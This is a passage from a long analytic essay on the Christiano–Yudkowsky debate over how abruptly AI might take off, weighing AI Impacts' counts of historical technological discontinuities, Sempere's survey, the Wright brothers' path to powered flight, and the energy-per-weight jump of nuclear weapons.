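In the exchange with readers, Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff by his own test, and perhaps 10–20% on the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagined. He gave similar odds to several other strange futures, including one with no explosive growth at all and one in which a single dominant power halts economic growth. He doubted he could be much less confident without running out of probability to divide among them.

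Christiano also withdrew his claim about the test that a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it would break any plausible historical precedent. A reader pointed out that one reconstruction of world output contains two comparably abrupt accelerations, roughly around the rise of farming, when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano distrusted the figures and expected later revisions to make the accelerations look less abrupt, but agreed that he had been wrong.

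Christiano's forecast also depended on timing, because it assumed that heavy investment would use up the easy gains before powerful AI arrived. When Yudkowsky asked what he would say if everything broke loose in 2025, Christiano said that some important assumptions behind the forecast would have failed and that he would not trust it much.

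## How often technologies have jumped

Yudkowsky took his examples of jumps from memory, and Christiano called such cases uncommon but gave no count. Judging who was closer to the truth requires defining a jump precisely enough to count cases. From about 2015 to 2019, AI Impacts worked on defining and counting jumps, and both sides in the 2021 conversations knew the results.

### Turning a jump into years

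The researchers collected record values over time for a measure of a technology, such as the weight of the largest ship or the pounds of cotton one person can clean in a day. At each new record, they judged whether progress so far looked more linear or exponential and calculated its average yearly rate. They then worked out how many years of progress at that rate the new record represented and subtracted the years that had actually passed.

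AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example in which a measure has been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and reaches 800 with a new device. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once shows no discontinuity.

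AI Impacts noted every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years *large*. It called a discontinuity *robust* if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to lie plainly outside it. When data are sparse or noisy, almost any new point will miss the trend line, so a miss is weak evidence of a discontinuity.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature, are a good real example of a jump. Mercury, the first one known, had to be cooled to 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911. By 1986 the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted was still around 30 K, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out anything much higher. A year later, a ceramic called yttrium barium copper oxide passed 90 K. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting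 temperature*, the record had been rising by 0.41 K a year. At that rate, a gain of about 60 K would have taken 146 years, so the jump came about 145 years early. AI Impacts reports 140 years, using more exact temperatures.

The result depends heavily on how slow the earlier progress was. After 1987 the average rate was 5.7 K a year, and if the record had already been rising that fast, the same 60 K gain would have counted as about ten years of progress. Grace saw the case more as a new technology speeding up progress than as a single leap, since related materials reached about 125 K by 1988. The fast period was short, at least for materials that work without enormous pressure. According to Argonne National Laboratory's press release *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, the previous record of −220 °F (about 133 K) had stood for more than 30 years.

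The shape of the fitted curve matters as much as the rate. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship SS *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with Royal Navy warships. Assuming exponential growth, it found a discontinuity of around 400 years. But the warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a steeper curve that reaches infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Nobody could have built ships of infinite size, and Grace did not know what to make of the case.

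The size of a jump can depend on the measure. Until 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. That year's transatlantic telegraph cable produced a discontinuity of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message, a length that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calls somewhat arbitrary. The cable took about 16 hours to send 98 words from Queen Victoria, and Grace calculated that a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within weeks. Its replacement in 1866 produced another discontinuity, of 1,335 years.

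AI Impacts had expected a jump to be more likely on such a narrow measure, because it leaves out every method of signalling that worked only on land. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) used a broader measure, the amount of data a link could carry multiplied by the distance, and found no discontinuity of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. In a January 2023 note on the same page, AI Impacts acknowledged uncorrected errors but thought they probably did not affect that conclusion.

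### The ten large jumps

Grace listed ten events that produced a large, robust discontinuity on at least one measure.

| Event | Measure | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
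| Transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying people or weapons across the Atlantic | 351 (for weapons) |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
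| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The five moderate cases were the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets that the United States shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa (2009).

Some of the ten had little effect on the world. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years before its owners sold it for laying cable, and it then laid the telegraph cable of 1866. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but the shells were small and the gun was accurate enough only to hit a city. Grace suspected that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had wanted one.

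Conversely, several famous inventions are missing from the list. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated. Deaths fell most steeply slightly before doctors could have used it widely, and an earlier drug was already fairly effective, though terrible to take. Book prices fell sharply after the printing press, but they had fallen about as sharply not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are doubtful. The size of a jump on a measure may not match its effect, so the list is a better guide to jumps in ability than to jumps in effect, and Christiano's thesis was mainly about effect.

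Other figures from the same project are much larger than ten. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the team updated until 2020, lists 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them large. These came from 63 events, because one event can break several trends at once, as the 1919 flight did for passengers and weapons. The 63 are the ten events in the table, the five moderate ones, and 48 more on trends too unclear for the result to mean much. AI Impacts kept the same event counts when it revised the page on its wiki in March 2021. Grace's own post gives the number of trends as both 37 and 38.

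### What a search for jumps can measure

The team collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, rather than choosing cases at random. It asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched online images for graphs with abrupt rises. About fifty of the suggestions had not been properly examined when the team wrote up its method. The team also chose measures partly for how likely they seemed to contain a jump and partly for whether records existed.

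Grace reported that 32% of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, each trend had about a 0.1% chance of a discontinuity in any given year, and discontinuities accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. AI Impacts warned that, because of how it chose the trends, these figures are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. But the team may also have undercounted jumps, because it examined many trends over only part of their history.

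In a comment on another survey, a member of the AI Impacts team later described the selection as a funnel. People notice a small share of all technologies and suggest them as possible jumps. The researchers drop the ones that look unpromising after a little reading, collect data on the rest, and find jumps in some of them. The 32% describes only this last stage, so it is the success rate of a search rather than the frequency of jumps among all technologies.

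Even so, Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common." Her team had found many in places where it was not particularly looking. One reader who reread the post two years later was surprised, because they had remembered it as finding that jumps barely happen, with nuclear weapons as a possible exception.

### What the jumps had in common

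Most of the discontinuities were in product features that people want but that are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as measuring such features, and these contained 73 of the 88 discontinuities and 32 of the 39 large ones. Six other trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, such as how much cotton one person could gin in a day. They had two discontinuities, neither of them large.

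Christiano's argument about crowded fields would predict this, since a feature that few people care about can improve suddenly once someone decides to spend money on it. But six trends are a small sample. Grace also found no jumps in three other trends that approximated the overall value of a technology, but these were the hardest to measure, so she was most likely to have missed a jump in them. She listed the effect of effort on jumps as a question still to investigate.

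Speed across the Atlantic produced four of the ten large events. A vehicle that can cover only half the distance doesn't appear in the record at all. The ballistic missile is the clearest case. It flies without power for most of its journey, so its range depends on the speed it reaches early on. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s could fly. Rockets could therefore improve smoothly for years, and the first one with enough range would still break the record by centuries of progress at the earlier rate.

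Grace pointed out that someone watching the rocket trend could have predicted this. The case partly supports both sides. An ability can grow smoothly while its effect arrives all at once, as Yudkowsky said, but people who measured the ability would have had warning.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace found a sharp change in the rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and 14 of those changes coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress. Most of the jumps came after 1800, but records are also much better from then on, and jumps haven't obviously become more frequent since.

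Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the dataset, returned to it in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022). He noticed that the first version of a major new device is almost always too poor to have much practical value. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser partly because his rivals were attempting more useful designs that were much harder to get right. Korzekwa gave the atomic bomb as the clearest exception to this pattern. He also thought that progress usually speeds up after a major advance, and often before it. For example, increasingly bright explosive flashes overtook searchlights 15 to 20 years before the laser.

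Korzekwa's patterns favour the gradualists, but he had not tested them rigorously, and he drew many of his examples from the earlier search for jumps. A reader objected that technologies such as computers, guns and mobile phones had developed without jumps, and that AI might do the same. Korzekwa thought this was basically right, and that there might be no clear "first version" of an AI that changes the world.

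### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Estimating how common jumps are requires a sample that nobody chose for its jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to build one in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, reasoning that its editors were not thinking about discontinuities when they wrote it. The list includes aviation, radar, condoms, furniture and roller coasters. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had jumped.

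Sempere judged that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. The 12 were aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. When MIRI published its 2021 conversations, he posted the whole list in the comments and said his rate was much higher than the 5% that kept coming up in the discussion.

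Sempere's sample is better than the AI Impacts one for this purpose, but his judgements are much looser. He had no fixed measure and no trend lines, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. He guessed that a closer study would confirm only a third of the 12 as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard, which would leave four in 50, or 8%. He also thought that standard was too strict, since it left out jumps for which good data do not exist.

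A participant in the 2021 conversations went through the 12 one by one. He accepted that printing was a relevant case and thought that rockets and aluminium probably were too. For petroleum, he asked whether the jump was only in the quantity people used, which happens whenever a better technology replaces a worse one, or also in people's ability to heat their homes or travel, which is what matters. Wartime radar improved quickly because governments spent heavily on it, which fits the gradualist view that more effort brings more progress.

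Sempere's transistor example was the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible. The participant replied that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they eventually replaced, and that their size advantage took decades of work. Someone else added that, in the economist William Nordhaus's data, growth in computation per dollar hardly changed around 1959, when engineers invented the MOSFET. Computation per dollar seems to be what buyers cared about, and it did not jump.

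Sempere had suggested that printing jumped because of an overhang, in which the Chinese had developed printing for a script with thousands of characters and Europeans then applied it to an alphabet, where it worked far better. A reader answered that European and Chinese printers had almost certainly had no contact. In his account, Gutenberg's most important innovation was a way of mass-producing metal type, which had no Chinese precedent, and Europe already had cheap paper from water-powered mills. Sempere marked his explanation as probably wrong. Printing may still be an example of a jump, but without that explanation it doesn't support an argument from overhang.

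Another commenter thought the exercise missed the point. He argued that with enough digging, anyone can find some graph on which an event looks smooth, including the Industrial Revolution and the spread of the coronavirus. He thought it more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond to them. Progress in large ships may have been continuous in European shipyards, but he doubted that the Aztecs experienced it that way. Sempere replied that he had not smoothed over sudden changes. He had counted radar as a jump, even though each set was only somewhat better than the last, because it made German submarines much less effective and gave the Germans so little time to adapt.

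### From a historical rate to a chance for AI

Even if 24% is the right figure, it is the chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history, while the takeoff debate was about a jump around the time AI reaches human level. Suppose a field has a 100-year history and a 24% chance of containing one big jump, equally likely in any year. The chance of a jump in a given decade is then a tenth of 24%, or 2.4%. The participant who went through Sempere's list made this argument without the calculation, and said that 24% overall was easily compatible with 5% at the human level.

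Sempere also estimated a yearly chance. In his sample, the average wait for a big jump was 88 years, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. He turned this into roughly a 1% chance a year for technologies that jump at all. If a technology has a 10% chance of being one of them, its overall chance is 0.1% a year, the same as Grace's average. For AI he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, relying on his experience as a forecaster rather than a formula. Those figures imply about a 5% chance of a big jump over ten years.

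But counting by years ignores how much progress a jump packs into a short time. Suppose a field advances 100 steps in 100 years, with 14 of them in a single jump and the rest at an even pace. A randomly chosen year has a 1% chance of containing the jump, while a randomly chosen step has a 14% chance of being part of it. Human-level ability is a step rather than a date, so the share of progress that comes in jumps is arguably the better guide to whether AI will reach it in a jump. Grace put that share at 14%.

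| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does a technology have a big jump at some point? | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| Does it have one that would pass as large and robust? | Sempere's guess of 4 of 50 | 8% |
| Does a big jump fall in one chosen decade out of ten? | 24% × 10/100 | 2.4% |
| Does AI have a large jump within ten years, on Sempere's adjusted figures? | 30% × 18% | About 5% |
| Does a jump carry the field past one chosen level? | Share of progress in large, robust jumps | 14%, probably less for typical technologies |

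None of these figures is a forecast. The 14% comes from trends that AI Impacts selected for their jumps, so the figure for an ordinary technology should be lower. Christiano's 30% estimate for a fast takeoff was higher than any of the four figures below the 24%. He was not relying on the historical rate alone.

The participant had further reasons for an estimate below the historical rate. Researchers had been working on AI for 60 years and by then had a lot of money, so the easy gains had probably been made already. Nobody could point to anything that would cause the jump. He thought people could have seen nuclear weapons and spaceflight coming, though he admitted this might be hindsight. The jump Yudkowsky feared was also far bigger than most of those on the list, as if the first weapon able to destroy a city had also been able to destroy the Earth. He put more probability on smaller jumps,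 such as output doubling in one year without first doubling in four.

A century of earlier progress is a strange measure for jumps in a field that moves as fast as AI. In the discussion of Sempere's post, a commenter imagined a secret American project that had been running for five years at a total cost of $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest known AI projects, which cost about $100 million. At the rate at which AI projects were then growing, it would be slightly under four years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts would not have counted it as even a moderate discontinuity. Yet a lead of that kind might be enough for the sort of takeover that worried Yudkowsky. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore weak evidence that AI will not produce a sudden shock.

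### Steamships and minds

People who expected an abrupt takeoff doubted that any of these rates applied to AI. In the 2021 chats, Rob Bensinger asked the others to imagine a reachable algorithm, different from current methods, that can reason about science as well as a person without enormous amounts of computing. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and he saw no reason to expect bigger jumps in ship sizes or bridge lengths in a universe that has one than in a universe that doesn't. He therefore didn't see how anyone could use data on ships to work out which universe this is.

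Yudkowsky strongly agreed. He compared the gradualists to observers at the start of the human line who tried to predict what was coming from how often earlier adaptations had helped animals in many environments at once, or from how much species varied in how high they flew. Such observers would have had plenty of data but would not have foreseen people leaving the atmosphere.

Ajeya Cotra replied that the comparison did not require bridges to resemble minds. She understood AI Impacts to be asking how often someone finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology when many people are already putting resources into improving it, as they are with both bridges and AI. Richard Ngo likewise thought that the record might show how competitive innovation is. Carl Shulman thought it was evidence about ideas, because across the vast range of technologies people have explored, including computer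 science, progress has rarely been so concentrated in a few discoveries that the small ones fail to average out. He expected AI to accelerate wildly as it began to improve itself, but he thought a huge algorithmic leap at exactly the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle" and gave it a low probability.

Shulman's argument answers Bensinger's. Nobody knows which of the two universes we live in, and if large leaps from a single idea have been rare in every field so far, that is some reason to doubt that AI will have one. The strength of that reason depends on how similar the other fields are to AI, and Bensinger thought the evidence from ships and buildings was tiny compared with the evidence from human intelligence. Cotra's version has a problem with the data. Most of the AI Impacts trends with jumps measured features that few people were trying to maximize, so they show little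 about fields where effort is intense.

Earlier progress in computing would be a closer comparison, and Sempere suggested repeating his survey on the history of computing alone. AI Impacts had only two trends from AI itself. Ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out on the graph. The other trend was the error rate in an annual image-recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years there either, but it had only two earlier years of results to calculate the trend from.

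## Powered flight

Both sides of the debate cited the airplane in support of their view. In a September 2021 discussion that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published as a transcript, Christiano said he expected AI to develop like early computers, cars, solar panels or airplanes, and that Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered that he could point to the Wright Flyer as easily as to the atomic bomb. Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made the first piloted powered flights in the Flyer in 1903.

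In his chat with Christiano a week earlier, Yudkowsky had denied that the Wrights' prototypes "flew but 80% slower" and had credited the brothers' focus on stability and their wind tunnel. Christiano said that somebody had to make the Flyer much better before it was important, that flying became more like an industry as this happened, and that this was closely related to why so few people had been working on it. Both could be right, because Yudkowsky's claim is about what the machine could do and Christiano's is about how much it mattered.

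### What flew before December 1903

Piloted flight began with gliders. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896, the longest about 820 feet. He steered by swinging his body below the wings. In August 1896 his glider stalled and fell about 50 feet, and he died the next day.

Powered aircraft also flew before 1903, but without anyone aboard. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched a steam-powered model over the Potomac River, and it flew more than half a mile. The US War Department later gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man. Langley's team catapulted this machine off a houseboat on 7 October and 8 December 1903 with his assistant Charles Manly at the controls, and it fell into the river both times.

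The Wrights tested gliders at Kitty Hawk, on the coast of North Carolina, in 1900, 1901 and 1902. They made at least 700 glides in 1902.

| Years | Machine | Pilot | Engine | Longest flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1891–1896 | Lilienthal's gliders | Yes | No | About 820 feet |
| 1896 | Langley's models | No | Yes | Over 4,000 feet |
| 1902 | Wright glider | Yes | No | 622 feet in 26 seconds |
| 1903 | Langley's full-size machine | Yes | Yes | None |
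| 1903 | Wright Flyer | Yes | Yes | 852 feet in 59 seconds |
| 1905 | Third Wright powered machine | Yes | Yes | About 24 miles in under 40 minutes |

Yudkowsky's remark is therefore too strong as he worded it. The 1902 glider did fly, with a pilot in control, and the Flyer was largely a bigger version of it with an engine and two propellers. On their longest flights, the glider was faster over the ground, at about 16 miles an hour to the Flyer's 10, although the Flyer had a much stronger headwind. But no glider could keep its height in still air. If "flew" means staying up under power with a person aboard, he was right that no earlier prototype did so, even slowly or badly.

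### What the Wrights added

Wilbur Wright once held something close to the missing-piece view. In a September 1901 lecture to engineers in Chicago, he divided the problem of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering. He thought others had largely solved the first two, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved the third.

Wilbur Wright was too hopeful about the wings. The 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift that he and Orville had calculated from published figures. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end, and tested up to 200 small wing shapes in it. They found that a standard number in the lift formula was much too high and that long, narrow wings worked better than short, broad ones. They used these results to design the 1902 glider, which flew far better.

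Yudkowsky's word "stability" is misleading. An aircraft is stable if it returns to steady flight by itself after a gust disturbs it. Langley and many others wanted stable machines. The Wrights knew from bicycles that a rider can manage an unstable vehicle by correcting it constantly, and they gave the pilot controls to do the same in the air. Cables twisted the wings to roll the machine, an elevator in front raised or lowered the nose, and from 1902 a movable rudder stopped it from swinging sideways in turns.

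They also made the Flyer's wings droop slightly towards the tips, which reduced its stability from side to side but made it less sensitive to gusts. Engineers who tested a full-size replica in a NASA wind tunnel in 1999 confirmed that it was also unstable in pitch, so once the nose began to rise or fall, it tended to keep going. It is less clear how far the brothers intended this. Yudkowsky's point still holds with "control" in place of "stability", because the Wrights worked first on a problem that better-funded rivals had neglected. The patent they applied for in 1903 covers the control system of a glider and includes no engine.

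Langley did not lack power either. Manly's engine gave about 52 horsepower and weighed about 200 pounds with its cooling water. The engine that the Wrights' mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built for the Flyer weighed nearly as much and gave about 12 horsepower.

By a rough calculation, 12 horsepower could be enough. The Flyer weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had about 90 pounds of drag, which takes about 7 horsepower to overcome at 30 miles an hour. The Wrights had used their wind-tunnel data to help design the propellers as rotating wings, and these turned roughly three-quarters of the engine's power, or about 9 horsepower, into useful thrust. If the propellers had wasted half the power, the remaining 6 horsepower would have been too little to keep the Flyer in level flight.

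Flight therefore depended on several components multiplied together, as in the missing-piece argument. But the Wrights had to improve at least three of them (control, wings and propellers), which took about four years. Progress below the threshold was also smooth in one respect, because a Flyer with too little power would still have glided a very long way, and each extra horsepower would have lengthened the glide until the machine could fly level.

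### From 12 seconds to 39 minutes

The Wrights made four flights on 17 December 1903. Orville flew 120 feet in 12 seconds, Wilbur 175 feet in about the same time, Orville 200 feet in 15 seconds, and Wilbur 852 feet in 59 seconds. A gust then overturned the Flyer and damaged it so badly that it never flew again. The longest flight barely exceeded Lilienthal's best glide, and the machine had needed a headwind of more than 20 miles an hour to take off from a short rail.

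The brothers moved to a field near Dayton in 1904, where the wind was lighter, and did not beat their 852-foot record until August. In September they built a catapult to help with take-off and flew their first full circle. In 1905 they moved the elevator further forward and gave the pilot separate control of the rudder, which made the third machine much easier to handle. On 5 October Wilbur flew it around the field for about 24 miles, until the fuel ran out.

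Flight distance increased by 37% from the 1902 glider to the Flyer, then about 150-fold over the next 22 months. The first powered flight made a new kind of flight possible, but most of the improvement in distance came afterwards. This fits Korzekwa's observation about poor first versions.

The Wrights' lead over everyone else is harder for a gradualist to explain. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, made the best flight yet in Europe, covering about 720 feet in 21 seconds. Wilbur had made a longer flight three years earlier. The Wrights had also spent under $1,000 by their own account, a small fraction of Langley's budget. In this case, a small team did have important knowledge that richer competitors lacked.

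Christiano, Ngo and colleagues discussed whether this knowledge counts as a secret in Thiel's sense. Rob Bensinger suggested that Christiano might deny it because many people could see how to build something like the Flyer but did not think it worth the trouble. The historical evidence is against this. Langley had a salary, a staff and a government grant, and he still did not see how to build such a machine. Hiram Maxim in Britain and Clément Ader in France had also built large steam-powered machines in the 1890s without achieving controlled flight.

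Christiano did not defend a claim that strong, and he conceded that the Wright brothers knew "a bit of stuff". Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano would accept that there was a secret here, but only because the industry was tiny and the invention nearly worthless in itself.

A commenter on the transcripts pointed out that inventors also needed to know how to test an aircraft safely. Anyone learning to fly in a new machine is likely to crash it, and may not survive to try a second design. The Wrights flew their gliders as tethered kites before riding in them. Wilbur had calculated that Lilienthal spent only about five hours in the air in five years, so nobody had much practice yet.

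### "Fifty years"

Yudkowsky had already used the Wrights in a 2017 essay, where he argued that major inventions often still seem decades away a few years before they arrive, even to the people who go on to make them. His examples were a physicist's doubts about atomic energy and Wilbur Wright's remark to Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. On the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligent AI, a page called *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* mentions Wilbur's dejection again and warns readers to be suspicious of media claims about what can and can't happen soon.

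Wilbur himself is the source of the remark. At a dinner of the Aéro-Club de France in Paris in November 1908, he confessed that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He told the story as a joke against himself and said he had avoided making predictions ever since. In a patent case in 1912, he recalled saying that men would fly, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville approved, gives the figure as a thousand years. These are all recollections, so the number is uncertain, but Wilbur almost certainly said something of the kind.

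The later accounts place the remark at the end of the 1901 season, when the new glider had disappointed the brothers and they were thinking of giving up. Within weeks Wilbur was lecturing in Chicago, and by the end of the year they had the wind-tunnel results. He was discouraged when he made the remark, so it should not be treated as a considered forecast. Still, he was wrong by a factor of 25 even though he probably knew more about the problem than anyone alive.

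Wilbur's remark is enough to support Yudkowsky's modest claim that an expert may not see an invention coming. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, since people repeat it only because it turned out to be wrong. Langley and Maxim made the opposite mistake and expected success that never came. A failed forecast also doesn't imply a jump, and the improvement Wilbur failed to predict was fairly steady. The brothers' longest flights were just under 400 feet in 1901, 622 feet in 1902 and 852 feet in 1903.

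People outside the field were further off. Two days after Langley's first failure, the *New York Times* guessed that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years. In January 1906, three months after Wilbur's 24-mile flight, *Scientific American* still doubted that the Wrights had done what they claimed. The brothers had discouraged visitors while they looked for a buyer, and they did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908. When Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans in August 1908, French aviators were astonished by what seemed to them a sudden change, nearly five years after the Wrights' first powered flight.

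### When the airplane began to matter

The airplane's early military history fits Christiano's claim about importance well. The Wrights offered their machine to the US Army in 1905, but the Army had just paid for Langley's failed airplane and turned them down. It signed a contract with them in 1908 and bought its first airplane in August 1909, for $30,000. Italian pilots flew the first airplane combat missions in autumn 1911, in Libya, and dropped a few small bombs by hand.

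Civilian uses took longer. The Wrights carried their first passenger, a mechanic, in May 1908. A pilot in India flew a bag of mail about six miles in February 1911, and the US Post Office began regular airmail service in May 1918. The first scheduled passenger line to use airplanes opened in Florida in January 1914. It took one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay and closed after about four months. Daily flights between London and Paris began in August 1919. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and more than a million in 1938.

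The airplane took about eight years to reach a battlefield and more than twenty to become an ordinary way to travel. Its importance grew along with the industry, as Christiano said. The countries fighting the First World War built well over 100,000 aircraft, and airlines started out with surplus planes and trained pilots from the war.

Christiano's explanation for why so few people worked on flight is only partly right. The Flyer had almost no practical value, and the field was tiny next to railways or shipping. However, the American and French governments had both paid for flying machines before 1903 because they expected a military use, but the designs they funded failed. Early aviation was too small to test his rule about crowded fields.

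Ajeya Cotra summarized Christiano's position as a general pattern in which new things first appear as poor prototypes, like the Flyer, and have a big effect only after a lot of investment, like the commercial aircraft of later decades. Bensinger answered, much as Yudkowsky's defender did about steam engines, that a prototype's effect depends on the physics of the particular technology.

The Flyer's numbers support his view. The plane mattered little because its 12-horsepower engine could barely lift one man, and nobody could fly it without long practice. It is one more case of a feeble first version, which is some evidence about AGI if such cases are common. But its weakness came from the engines and wings of 1903, which don't explain why a first AGI would have to be feeble too.

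### Which records jumped

AI Impacts looked for jumps in two measures of flight. For speed, *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976 and finds only one jump of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate. That was in 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. Records had been rising by about 16 miles an hour a year, and from then until 1965 they rose by about 129 a year. The airplane's speed therefore improved smoothly for half a century. However, the series starts with the Wrights, so it cannot show whether the invention of the airplane was a jump.

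The speed of passengers crossing the Atlantic jumped in June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight at an average of 106 knots, compared with about 26 for the fastest liner of the time. This is the 351-year jump in Grace's list of ten. AI Impacts also found four later, much smaller jumps by aircraft, ranging from 19 years (the Focke-Wulf Condor in 1938 and Concorde in 1973) to 25 years (the Lockheed Constellation in 1945). It took the size of the 1919 jump as support for the idea that large discontinuities come from fundamental changes in technology.

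By then the fundamental change was more than fifteen years old. Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber whose two engines produced about 360 horsepower each, together sixty times the Flyer's power. The longest flight had grown from about 24 miles in 1905 to nearly 1,900 in 1919, doubling roughly every two years. As with the ballistic missile, anyone who followed range could have guessed that the crossing was near. The crossing didn't transform travel either, and more people crossed the Atlantic by sea than by air until the late 1950s.

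Flight advanced suddenly on two kinds of measure. The time a piloted airplane could stay up under power went from nothing to 59 seconds in one day, and the speed of crossing an ocean jumped once airplanes had the range to do it. Yudkowsky's claim holds for the first. On distance, speed, military use and passengers carried, the airplane progressed gradually, as Christiano described. As a guide to how soon a new technology changes the world, the airplane favors Christiano. It is weaker evidence against a jump in ability, because three years after the first flight nobody else had caught up with the Wrights.

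## Was the atomic bomb a jump?

Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his pattern, and they rank first on AI Impacts' list of ten large jumps, with a gain equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. But that ranking rests on one measure, the energy a bomb releases for its weight. The change in 1945 was smaller or harder to see in cost, in the damage from a single air raid and in the balance of power between countries.

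An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Each split releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, so the reaction can multiply through the material in about a millionth of a second. Only a few materials, called fissile, can do this, and only above a minimum amount called the critical mass. The American bombs of 1945 used uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so the Americans made it in nuclear reactors.

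### Energy per kilogram

An explosive's *relative effectiveness* is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the explosion of one kilogram of it, so TNT scores 1. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive that scored 2. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Kilotons per kilogram* (2013), the Hiroshima bomb weighed 4,400 kg and exploded with the force of about 15 kilotons (15 million kg) of TNT, which gives it a score of about 3,400. The Nagasaki bomb, at about 20 kilotons and 4,700 kg, scores about 4,300.

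Grace (2015) found that the relative effectiveness of explosives had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times when nuclear weapons arrived. At 550 years or more per doubling, eleven doublings amount to at least 6,000 years of progress. AI Impacts' later *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years. It measures up to the Nagasaki bomb, which it treats as the first nuclear weapon although it was the third to explode. This barely affects the estimate, because the Hiroshima bomb was only about a third of a doubling less effective. The choice of curve matters more, but AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years with a straight line or with an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder.

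Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributed the jump to a natural gap in energy density between chemical and nuclear materials. Chemical explosives rearrange the electrons of atoms, while nuclear reactions rearrange the nuclei, which a much stronger force holds together. The most energetic chemical fuel in her table, hydrogen, stores 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the least energetic nuclear source stores about 4,000 times as much. No material lies in between, so people could not increase energy density from one to the other in small steps.

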